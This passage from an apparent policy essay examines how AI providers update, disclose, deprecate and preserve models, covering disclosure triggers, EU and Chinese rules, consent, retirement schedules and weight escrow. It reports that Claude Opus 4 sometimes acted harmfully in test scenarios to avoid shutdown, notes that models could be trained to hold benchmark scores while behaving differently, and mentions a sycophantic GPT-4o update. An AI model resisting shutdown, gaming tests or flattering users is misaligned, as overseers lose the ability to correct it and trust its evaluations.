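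A provider knows which version it tested, so it can easily name that version and say if it was an earlier candidate. Checking the claim is harder, but a provider could help by publishing its test questions, settings and marking rules. Suppose it reports that a model handled 98% of 1,000 requests safely, and an auditor who repeats the test gets 95%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand attempts, so the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the served system differs from the tested one. A matching score would be much weaker evidence that the two are the same, since a different model could also reach 98%.

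A provider can train its next model to answer published test questions, so it could keep some questions private and share them with an independent auditor. An auditor with access to the provider's servers could also compare the hashes of the tested model files with those of the files in use, but would need to check the prompts, filters and routing separately.

Once the last service offering a closed model retires it, nobody outside the company can repeat the model's safety evaluation, even if the report named the right snapshot.

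### Contracts that limit outside testing

Of the nine providers, only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, in a clause against using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking and count them as restrictions, so they classify three of the nine providers as permissive. On a narrower reading, eight of the nine permit benchmarking. The uncertainty may still deter researchers who lack a lawyer.

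Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 are the three providers without such clauses, and none of them scored more than 15 points overall. Cohere had the highest share of available points and has the strictest clause. Together AI, the only host to state each model's precision, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Providers have these clauses because a rival could collect millions of answers to train a copy of the model, or publish a slanted comparison. But a provider can forbid copying and still let people measure how the model behaves.

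Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The ban on commercial aims should not exclude deployers. An insurer that uses a model, for example, has thousands of real claims with known outcomes, and few academics could build as good a test. It should be able to publish evidence that a new version wrongly rejects more claims. The notification rule also needs care, because a provider that knew about a test in advance could treat the tester's requests differently.

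### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall would replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
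| Measured drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the model's documentation |
| Changed component | A new system prompt, filter, search source, router, tool, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

A tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens before the model processes it.

A duty to log every component change would have covered several changes that surprised users. Luka would have had to log Replika's new filters, and OpenAI would have had to log the lower reasoning settings of January 2026 when it made them, not 25 days later. Neither company could have avoided this duty by deciding that its change was too small to matter.

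A provider that keeps sending the same prompts to its live service can also use the drift trigger to catch faults it doesn't know about. The trigger would then lead to an investigation as well as a notice.

The proposal's component trigger covers the parts around the model, so a provider that retrained or compressed the weights would have to disclose this only if its tests showed a large enough effect. The sycophantic GPT-4o update might have gone undisclosed under this rule, since OpenAI's own tests missed the flattery. A broad enough set of prompts might have revealed the drift, but only if someone had included the right kind of conversation. It would be safer to treat every change to the weights or their precision as a changed component, which the provider must log even if it finds no effect.

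### Would the triggers work?

Any threshold is partly arbitrary, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open where to set the limits. If a provider had to report only increases in refusals of more than two percentage points, it could leave a rise of 1.9 points unreported, even if most of the new refusals concerned medicines and made the model useless to a clinic. Separate limits for medicine, law and other sensitive subjects would reduce this problem. The term "material change" is arbitrary too, and it lets the provider decide what is material after seeing the results. A fixed limit at least lets outsiders argue about whether the provider exceeded it.

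The version a provider compares against matters as much as the size of the limit. If five updates each add one point to the refusal rate, a provider that compares each version with the one before never exceeds the two-point limit, even though refusals rise by five points in total. If it has to compare each version with the last one it disclosed, it must report the third update.

Providers could also train their models to keep scores steady on the reference tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private tests, but accept that neither would completely solve the problem.

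Another worry is the number of notices. A large provider may adjust its prompts, filters and routing many times a week, and deployers would soon stop reading emails about every adjustment. The component trigger requires only a log, though, which software can search if it is machine-readable. An insurer's system could ignore changes to image tools and alert staff to any change that affects the snapshot the insurer uses. Providers could reserve direct messages for changes with a measurable effect or an approaching deadline.

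If a provider publishes the exact phrase that a filter blocks, attackers know what to rephrase. The provider can keep the rule secret and still disclose its effect on legitimate users, from which attackers would learn very little. For example, it might report that, since 3 March, a named snapshot has refused more requests about medicines, that wrong refusals on 2,000 permitted questions rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, and that the weights are the same. A hospital whose assistant handles 400 such questions a day could then expect about five more wrong refusals daily and assign staff to handle them. For an urgent security hole, the provider could inform a regulator immediately and publish the details once the hole is fixed.

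Abraham and Bucknall expect resistance because the triggers would cost providers money, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes quietly. They point out that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to report changes and sometimes repeat tests, though they do not claim that AI carries the same risks.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as GPT-5, to document how their models work and keep the documentation current. This information goes to the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build the model into their own systems, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. An insurer that uses the model this way could therefore receive some of it, but people who use a chatbot do not.

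In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date. A guide from the law firm Kennedys, *Transparency, copyright, security*, adds that they must revise a standard form after relevant changes, including model updates, and keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years from the date the model went on the market. A regulator could use these records to reconstruct a model's history long after its retirement.

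The form accepts weaker evidence of authenticity for hosted models, which providers can update silently, than for models whose files providers distribute. One of its questions, as reproduced by the compliance-software company Dastra, asks for evidence of "model authenticity" where available. Providers can answer with a secure hash for a distributed model or a web address for a hosted service. Unlike a hash, a web address can stay the same while the provider replaces everything behind it.

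The code has further rules for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. According to Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers must report each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, and serious incidents to the authorities. They must also have a framework for managing these risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they should revise this framework after significant changes in the model or its environment. The public sees a summary of the framework.

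These rules suit changes to a model's weights better than changes to the serving layer. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to model providers, not to AI systems. Abraham and Bucknall warn that current obligations apply mainly to the model, although users interact with the whole system around it.

The wording is also vague about how large a change must be. The Commission's guidelines offer an indicative threshold based on computing power for one legal purpose, deciding when a modification is substantial. Abraham and Bucknall note that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning. Computing power is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change, since experiments on emergent misalignment produced broad changes with very small adapters.

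The rules have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or ordering a recall.

### EU consumer law on changed services

Consumers have more direct rights under an older law. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital services that a trader supplies over a period of time. It applies when the trader changes the service more than is necessary to keep it working as the contract and the law require. The trader may make such a change only if:

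- the contract allows it and gives a valid reason for it
- the consumer pays nothing extra
- the trader informs the consumer clearly and comprehensibly.

If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer may end the contract free of charge. The trader must then tell the consumer reasonably in advance, in a durable form such as an email, what will change, when it will change, and that they have the right to end the contract. The consumer has 30 days to do so, counted from the notice or the change, whichever comes later.

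Consumers lose the right to leave if the trader lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the legal requirements. A version with a serious security hole, for instance, may not meet them. A provider must therefore either keep a compliant old version available or let dissatisfied customers leave.

For an EU customer who had bought a year of Replika mainly for its romantic features, their removal would surely count as more than a minor change, and a Reddit post after the event would hardly count as reasonable advance notice. Under Article 19, the customer could have ended the contract without charge. Luka later let earlier customers return to the old version, which was close to the alternative in the directive but came weeks after the change.

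For AI services, the right to end the contract has practical limits. Monthly subscribers can usually leave soon anyway, and users on free plans get no money back. Ending the contract also doesn't bring back a companion or a familiar work tool. Article 19 protects consumers, so an insurer that buys API access has to negotiate its own terms. A seemingly small update may also be hard to classify. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a legal analysis of the directive, starts with the question of what a modification is. A model that becomes slightly more flattering may harm a user who doesn't notice the change, and to end the contract, that user would have to show that the effect was more than minor.

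The exception for keeping a service in conformity is useful in emergencies because it lets a provider close a security hole or withdraw a faulty update without waiting for customers to consider their options.

### China's rules on human-like AI services

China's rules for companion chatbots and similar services, adopted on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the adopted text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 20 requires a provider that stops offering the human-like service to tell users beforehand or, if that is impossible, to publish an announcement promptly. The rules do not expressly require advance notice when a provider withdraws a single feature.

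Article 19 of the draft also covered providers that "take relevant functions offline" and listed advance notice among the measures they should take, according to the English version in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The adopted article does not contain that wording, so it probably doesn't apply when a provider removes romance from a companion that otherwise keeps talking. It is less clear whether it applies when a general assistant drops its only companion feature, because the provider has then arguably stopped its whole human-like service.

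Providers must also carry out a safety assessment when new technology causes a major change in the service. They submit it to the provincial authority, so users may not learn of the change. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules cover only services with continuing emotional interaction and exclude customer service and work assistants. In serious cases, fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Authorities can also stop the service, which is a much stronger threat to a large company than the fine.

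The rules themselves seem to have led to some withdrawals. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) reports that the two companies disabled user-created agents in their large assistants, Doubao and Qwen, days before the rules took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. Users protested at losing their chat histories. Article 16 of the new rules lets users copy such records, but it was not yet in force.

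### Notice, choice and consent

Notice means the provider tells people about a change. Choice means they can keep the old version or switch to an acceptable alternative. Consent means the provider applies the change to them only after they have understood it and agreed, and they can refuse without losing the service.

Companies sometimes present notice as if it were consent. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT in August 2025, subscribers could choose to keep using it. The later notice of its retirement gave users time to prepare but no option to keep the model. Version pinning comes closest to consent because the deployer decides when to switch, but only until the snapshot's retirement date.

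Individual consent to every update would be unworkable for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A provider with 500 million users might release six updates a year. If 2% of the people on the newest version refused each update and kept their old model permanently, about 108 million people would be spread over 12 old models after two years, and the provider would have to run and monitor all of them. Asking so often would also make consent less meaningful, since many people would click "accept" just to get back to their conversation.

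Some changes shouldn't depend on users' consent. If a model helps people plan attacks, the users who refuse the fix may be the people it is meant to stop. A vote wouldn't solve this either, because a majority can approve an update that harms some users. In OpenAI's A/B test, for example, users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o.

A provider can still give people a say over the timing of less urgent changes. It could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months, let each person try the new one and go back, and announce at the start when the old one will be retired. People could then finish a project or compare the versions on their own work. They would not be consenting to the old model's retirement, and the provider shouldn't claim that they were.

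The case for asking users individually about a change is stronger when it mainly affects the person asked. For example, making an AI companion colder towards one user protects nobody else, unless its earlier behaviour was dangerous. The provider could describe the change in plain language and keep the companion's old manner until the user decides.

### Can the terms of service supply consent?

Many online services reserve the right in their terms to change or discontinue features. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that a company can't list every future update when a customer signs up, and a customer who dislikes an update can leave. The flexibility also helps the company keep prices down and repair faults quickly.

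But a customer who accepts the clause agrees that the provider can make changes, without agreeing to any particular change. Someone who joined Replika for romantic conversation and accepted a general clause could not have known that it would one day allow Luka to remove the romance. Leaving also becomes harder over time. A customer loses nothing by rejecting the terms on the first day, but after two years may have a business routine or a relationship that depends on the service.

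Article 19 of the directive requires more than a contract term that allows changes. A term that permits any change for any reason hardly gives a valid reason for a particular one. Even with a better term, the provider must inform consumers and, if the harm is more than minor, let them leave or keep the old version. Continuing to use the service after a notice is also weak evidence of consent, because some people won't have read the notice and others will have no better alternative.

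A narrower clause would come closer to real agreement, because customers would know roughly what they had accepted. It could permit immediate security fixes, allow a replacement model after a stated notice period, and require the user's separate consent before the provider changes an AI companion's personality. Business customers can negotiate such limits, and consumer regulators could require them where individuals have no bargaining power.

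These disclosures don't reach people who are affected by a model but don't use it. When an insurer uses a model to sort claims, the claimants have no contract with the model's provider and may never learn who it is. The insurer agreed to the provider's terms for its own business, and that agreement can't count as the claimants' consent. Claimants need an explanation of the decision from the insurer and a member of its staff who can reverse it, whichever version of the model was used.

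## What continuity can a provider promise for a long-term role?

An organisation that plans to use a model for ten years needs to know how long the model will stay available and what will happen when it goes. The main providers and cloud hosts publish rules about this for developers. The details below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, AWS's *Model lifecycle* (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, which runs Bedrock) and similar pages from OpenAI and Microsoft:

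| Service | Minimum notice | Minimum service life | When the model ends | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None | Requests fail | End with the base model |
| Anthropic's API | 60 days | Usually a year, described as tentative | Requests fail | Not mentioned |
| Google's Gemini API | No fixed period | None | Google has recently sent requests to a newer model | Not mentioned |
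| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days | 18 months, or 12 for some models | Standard deployments switch to a newer model unless the customer opts out | Can outlast the base model |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Varies by model; 12 months for those launched before 7 September 2026 | Requests fail | End with the base model |

### How the rules work in practice

OpenAI promises the longest notice, but a notice period doesn't guarantee a model a minimum lifespan. Under its rule, OpenAI could release a model in March, announce its retirement in April and shut it down in October. It can also give less notice if "safety or compliance concerns" require it.

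In April 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down 11 models and six fine-tuned versions on 23 October. By 18 November it no longer listed these shutdowns as upcoming. But it gave three months' notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, all of which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

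The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI advised users of the GPT-5 snapshot to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best available. That suits customers who can switch quickly, but an organisation that needs months of testing may prefer a slightly older replacement that it can count on.

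Anthropic now gives little more than its minimum notice. In 2025 it announced the retirements of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months ahead, but its six announcements between December 2025 and November 2026 came only 60 to 62 days ahead. However, it publishes an earliest retirement date for most current models, usually a year after release. Some models last longer, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which was still available in early December 2026, seven weeks after its earliest retirement date.

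Google has replaced models without advance notice in its changelog. On 8 October 2026, it announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash were already going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had released 3.7 Flash for general use only eight weeks earlier and had advertised an introductory price that would last until 31 December. In September, it had promised to serve its Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". Forty-five days later, it gave customers 29 days' notice that it would stop serving two of them.

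Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a similar announcement of 1 December. Google gave two weeks' notice that it would redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, nine weeks after Argon's general release. It assured developers that their software would keep working, but warned that Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks, which costs more and delays the answer.

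Microsoft is more predictable. Under its May 2026 rules, it sets a retirement date when it launches a model for general use, closes the model to new customers after 12 months and grants no extensions. When a model retires, customers with standard deployments can either let Microsoft move them to the replacement or have the deployment stop working so that nobody uses an untested model by accident.

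Some models last longer on Bedrock than on their developer's own API, as Command R did, but other hosts may withdraw a model before its developer does. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gave 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 5, almost eight months before the earliest date Anthropic might retire it. DigitalOcean, another host, emails customers 14 days before retiring a model, though it may change this notice period for commercial models from companies such as Anthropic.

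A customer with a fine-tuned model also loses the work that went into training it. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 together with the base model in January 2027. Eight days earlier, it will stop its remaining self-service customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft plans to serve fine-tuned GPT-4.1 until October 2027. When it announced extended support for fine-tuned GPT-4o, Microsoft acknowledged that not every customer could retrain and evaluate a replacement in the few months before retirement. Hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to the company's blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

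### Kept weights and continued access

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it expresses about future models, but the company does not promise to act on them.

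Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page for people moving between models.

Safety was one of Anthropic's reasons for the commitments. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved harmfully to avoid being shut down and replaced when it had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes to make this less likely with a retirement process that models find less troubling, though it reported no test of that idea. Its other reasons were the loss to users and to research, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally.

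Anthropic could bring back a model whose weights it has kept, but customers can't use the model while it is only in storage. Storing a model is also much cheaper than keeping it available. DeepSeek's V4-Flash takes up about 568 gigabytes, so storing it would cost about $11 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Keeping it available requires a server that holds all the weights in fast memory, even when nobody is using the model. At an assumed $20 an hour, one such server would cost $14,600 a month.

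Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. A provider that releases a model every three months and keeps each one for 18 months will be running six at a time. If it kept each one for ten years, it would eventually be running 40.

Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat application and to developers who apply for API access. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company chose this model partly because many users and researchers were fond of its character. Anthropic also set up a newsletter for essays by the model, which had expressed an interest, when interviewed, in sharing its reflections.

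This shows that a provider can retire a model as a main product and still keep it running for people who want it. But a deployer couldn't plan ten years of work around that access, because Anthropic decides which developers get it, has not said how long it will last, and has not committed to doing the same for other models.

### How many replacements would ten years require?

GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months. If every model lasted that long, a ten-year role would need five replacements. GPT-5.6 is due to leave ChatGPT after about five and a half months. At that rate, the same role would need 21 replacements.

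Those figures assume that the user starts relying on each model on the day of its release. Suppose the insurer tests every model for three months first. It would then get 18 months of use from a model that lasts 21 months, but only two and a half from one that lasts five and a half. Suppose also that each replacement takes 500 hours of staff time at €50 an hour, or €25,000. Over ten years, the insurer would face:

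| How long each model lasts | Replacements without testing first | Replacements with three months' testing | Cost of testing replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 months (GPT-4o in ChatGPT) | 5 | 6 | €150,000 |
| 18 months (Microsoft's usual term) | 6 | 7 | €175,000 |
| 12 months (Anthropic's usual minimum) | 9 | 13 | €325,000 |
| 5.5 months (GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT) | 21 | 47 | €1,175,000 |

In the last case, the insurer would have to start testing the next model before it had finished testing the current one. It would also need a suitable new model to appear every two and a half months.

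The staff cost is invented and would differ widely between organisations. Organisations can also reuse much of the work. An insurer, for example, only has to build a good set of test claims once. New models bring benefits too, such as fewer errors or lower prices. Developers usually get longer than ChatGPT users do before they lose access to a model. As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI had announced no shutdown date for GPT-5.6 in the API.

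Still, testing time matters a lot when models are short-lived. If the service life falls to about a quarter, from 21 months to five and a half, the insurer needs almost eight times as many replacements, rather than about four times as many.

### Longer support, and paying for more time

A provider could choose some snapshots for long-term support and promise to keep each for, say, five years. This would cost much less than keeping every model. Suppose the provider that runs six models at a time selects one release every two years. Keeping each selected model for five years instead of the usual 18 months would add an average of 1.75 models to the six, and keeping each for ten years would add 4.25.

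Long-term support would spare customers most replacements, but like pinning it would preserve faults in the weights and leave the model's knowledge to age.

The interface would also have to stay the same. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting and two related ones for every model, and Google has deprecated the same settings. Software that sends them will get an error from Anthropic's new version even if the model hasn't changed. Customers can avoid this on older Claude models by staying on an earlier API version, so long-term support would have to include that version. Losing the temperature setting also makes monitoring harder, because the border-input method depends on setting a low temperature.

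Some customers can already pay for extra time with a retiring model. For Bedrock models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a phase called public extended access, which starts at least three months into the notice period and lasts at least three more. The model's provider sets the price, and AWS tells customers to expect it to be higher. AWS doesn't mention such a phase in its rules for newer models, though it allows private arrangements between a customer and the provider. OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity to some developers after it shuts down a model.

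For a small deployer, a higher price per request may hardly matter. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* quotes Bedrock's extended-access price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If each of the insurer's 20 daily claims used 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it would pay 90 cents a day, or about $330 a year. Even at ten times that price, another year with the old model would cost far less than testing a new one. A company with a million requests of the same size per day would pay $45,000 daily and have much more reason to switch to a cheaper model.

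These arrangements are weak because customers negotiate them late. By the time a provider announces a retirement, the customer may depend on the model, and the provider can charge more for that reason or refuse an extension. Customers would be better protected if they could buy the right to an extension at the start, with a maximum price and a fixed number of years. Few chat users could negotiate that, so a provider would have to offer it as a standard product.

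### Weights held outside the company

In software escrow, a supplier deposits a program's source code with an independent agent, who releases it to customers if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. A model provider could deposit its weights in the same way. This would cover the provider's closure, which Anthropic's commitment does not, because Anthropic promises to keep its weights only for the lifetime of the company.

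Besides the weights, the deposit should contain the program that runs them, the tokenizer, the system prompt, the filters and the settings. The escrow agent should periodically load everything onto a server, ask a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those of the live service. Otherwise customers might not discover that a file is missing until after the provider goes bankrupt.

Providers have good reasons to hesitate, because weights are among their most valuable secrets and a thief could remove a model's safeguards. An agent could reduce the risk by encrypting the files and dividing the key among several organisations, so that no single employee or company could open them. But once somebody had copied the weights, the provider could not recover them through a contract.

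Escrow that releases the weights only in bankruptcy also doesn't help customers when a solvent provider retires a model, which is much more common. The contract would need to make retirement a release event too. Providers would probably resist this, since the old model could compete with the new one and might contain techniques they still use.

Users don't need the provider's permission to keep a model running if its weights are openly released. AWS plans to remove DeepSeek-R1, Mistral 7B and several versions of Meta's Llama from Bedrock on 30 March 2027. Customers can download the weights and run these models on their own machines, or move to another host. They would still have to test the new setup, but they could keep the same weights. Users of a closed model usually can't keep running it once the last service stops offering it.

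The cost of running an open model depends mainly on its size. Mistral 7B has about 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single good graphics card. V4-Flash needs a large server, which would cost about $175,000 a year at the assumed $20 an hour. That is far too much to spend on 20 claims a day, so the insurer would do better to use a host that serves many customers and keep its own copy of the weights in case the host drops the model.

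Running a model for ten years also takes skilled people to maintain the filters, fix security holes and move the model to new machines when the old ones wear out. New chips or supporting software can slightly change the model's answers, so the insurer would still have to repeat its tests. If the best open model is clearly worse at sorting claims than a closed one, the insurer would accept more errors in return for stability.

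### What should a continuity guarantee contain?

A continuity guarantee is binding, so it belongs in the contract, with a remedy if the provider breaks it. Without a remedy, the provider can treat a minimum notice period as a goal. The remedy for giving three months' notice instead of six, for example, could be a refund and a fixed payment towards the customer's cost of moving to another model.

The provider should set a minimum service life when it launches the model, as Microsoft does, and make it much longer than the time customers need for testing. With a five-year minimum and three months' testing, the insurer would get 57 months of use from each model. It would need only two replacements in ten years, at a cost of €50,000. The promise should cover the interface and numerical precision as well as the weights, and require notice of every change to the filters. It should also bind the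 company that sells access to the model, since Anthropic's earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 5 did not help T-Systems' customers.

Customers also need a period when both the old and new models are available. Microsoft makes a replacement available about 90 days before retirement, or about 30 days for customers with reserved capacity. Ninety days would just cover the insurer's three months of testing and leave no time to correct anything. Six months would allow for a failed test and a few weeks of real work with the new model. On Bedrock, customers may lose access to a model during its notice period if they don't use it for 15 days, so the insurer would have to keep sending requests to the old model to keep it as a fallback.

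When the overlap ends, customers should be able to choose whether the new model replaces the old one automatically or the service stops. A shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours might prefer an untested model to none. The insurer would probably rather have its software fail and send claims to staff.

Records and memory should be portable. Businesses need their past requests and answers, the version and settings used, their test sets and any fine-tuning examples. People who use a chat application need their conversations and a readable list of what the system has saved in memory about them, in a format that other services can import. A new model can then be given the facts that a user has a sister and dislikes long emails, but it may use them differently, so importing the memory would not bring back a companion like the GPT-4o user's "Rui".

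People who rely on a model for emotional support need more help than a migration guide for programmers. The provider should tell them about the change early and in plain language, let them try the replacement while the old model is still available, and offer contact with a trained person. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that an option to return to the old model would ease the loss for some, but the provider can't keep that option open forever.

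A provider can also close an old model to new users before retiring it, so that fewer people are affected. Microsoft does this six months before retirement, and AWS does it when the notice period starts. A longer gap would be better for a companion, because people can become attached within months.

Finally, the provider must be able to withdraw a model in an emergency, but only on narrow grounds stated in advance. The contract could limit emergencies to a binding legal order, or to evidence of serious harm that filters or restrictions can't adequately prevent. A broader phrase such as "safety or compliance concerns" could cover almost anything. High costs, a shortage of computing capacity or bad publicity would not qualify. The provider would have to give its reason and evidence, at least to a regulator. An independent reviewer could then decide within, say, 30 days whether the withdrawal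 was justified.

### Cost, bankruptcy and dangerous models

A guarantee like this would raise prices, and many customers don't need it. Someone who uses a model to draft emails loses little when it changes. Providers could therefore sell long-term support separately, for a few snapshots, to customers whose testing costs justify the price. Small providers might not be able to offer it. Computing capacity is also limited, and in a shortage providers will be tempted to break even a well-paid promise, so the remedy for breaking it has to cost them more than keeping it would.

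If the provider goes bankrupt, a payment it owes may be worth nothing. The model would stay available only if someone else had the weights, the right to use them, the machines and the money. Suppose 200 customers want five more years of a model that fits on one $20-an-hour server. The server would cost $876,000, or $4,380 per customer, before paying any staff. Customers could build up this sum in a separate fund while the provider was still solvent, and a host could agree in advance to take over. Lawyers would have to protect the fund and the licence from the provider's creditors.

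Continuity is harder to guarantee for a model found to be harmful, because the guarantee would keep that model available. If the model helps people make weapons, the provider should withdraw it from everyone, even if it promised continued access. But some harms depend on how people use the model. A model that encourages delusions in long personal conversations may still sort insurance claims safely. The provider could end its use as a companion and let the insurer keep using it, provided the insurer checked that the fault didn't affect its work.

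The remedy must not discourage a provider from acting on such a fault. A provider that would owe hundreds of millions in compensation for withdrawing a dangerous model would have a reason to play down the evidence. The contract could limit the remedy to a refund and help with moving when the reviewer confirms an emergency, and require full compensation only when the reviewer finds the withdrawal unjustified. The insurer would still need a way to keep working from the first day, such as a second model it had already tested or enough trained staff to sort 20 claims.

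Escrow agents would need the same power to refuse. If a provider withdrew a model because it was dangerous and then went bankrupt, the agent should not release the weights. Nobody has that power over openly released weights. The provider can publish a warning and a corrected version, but anyone who has downloaded the old model can keep using it.
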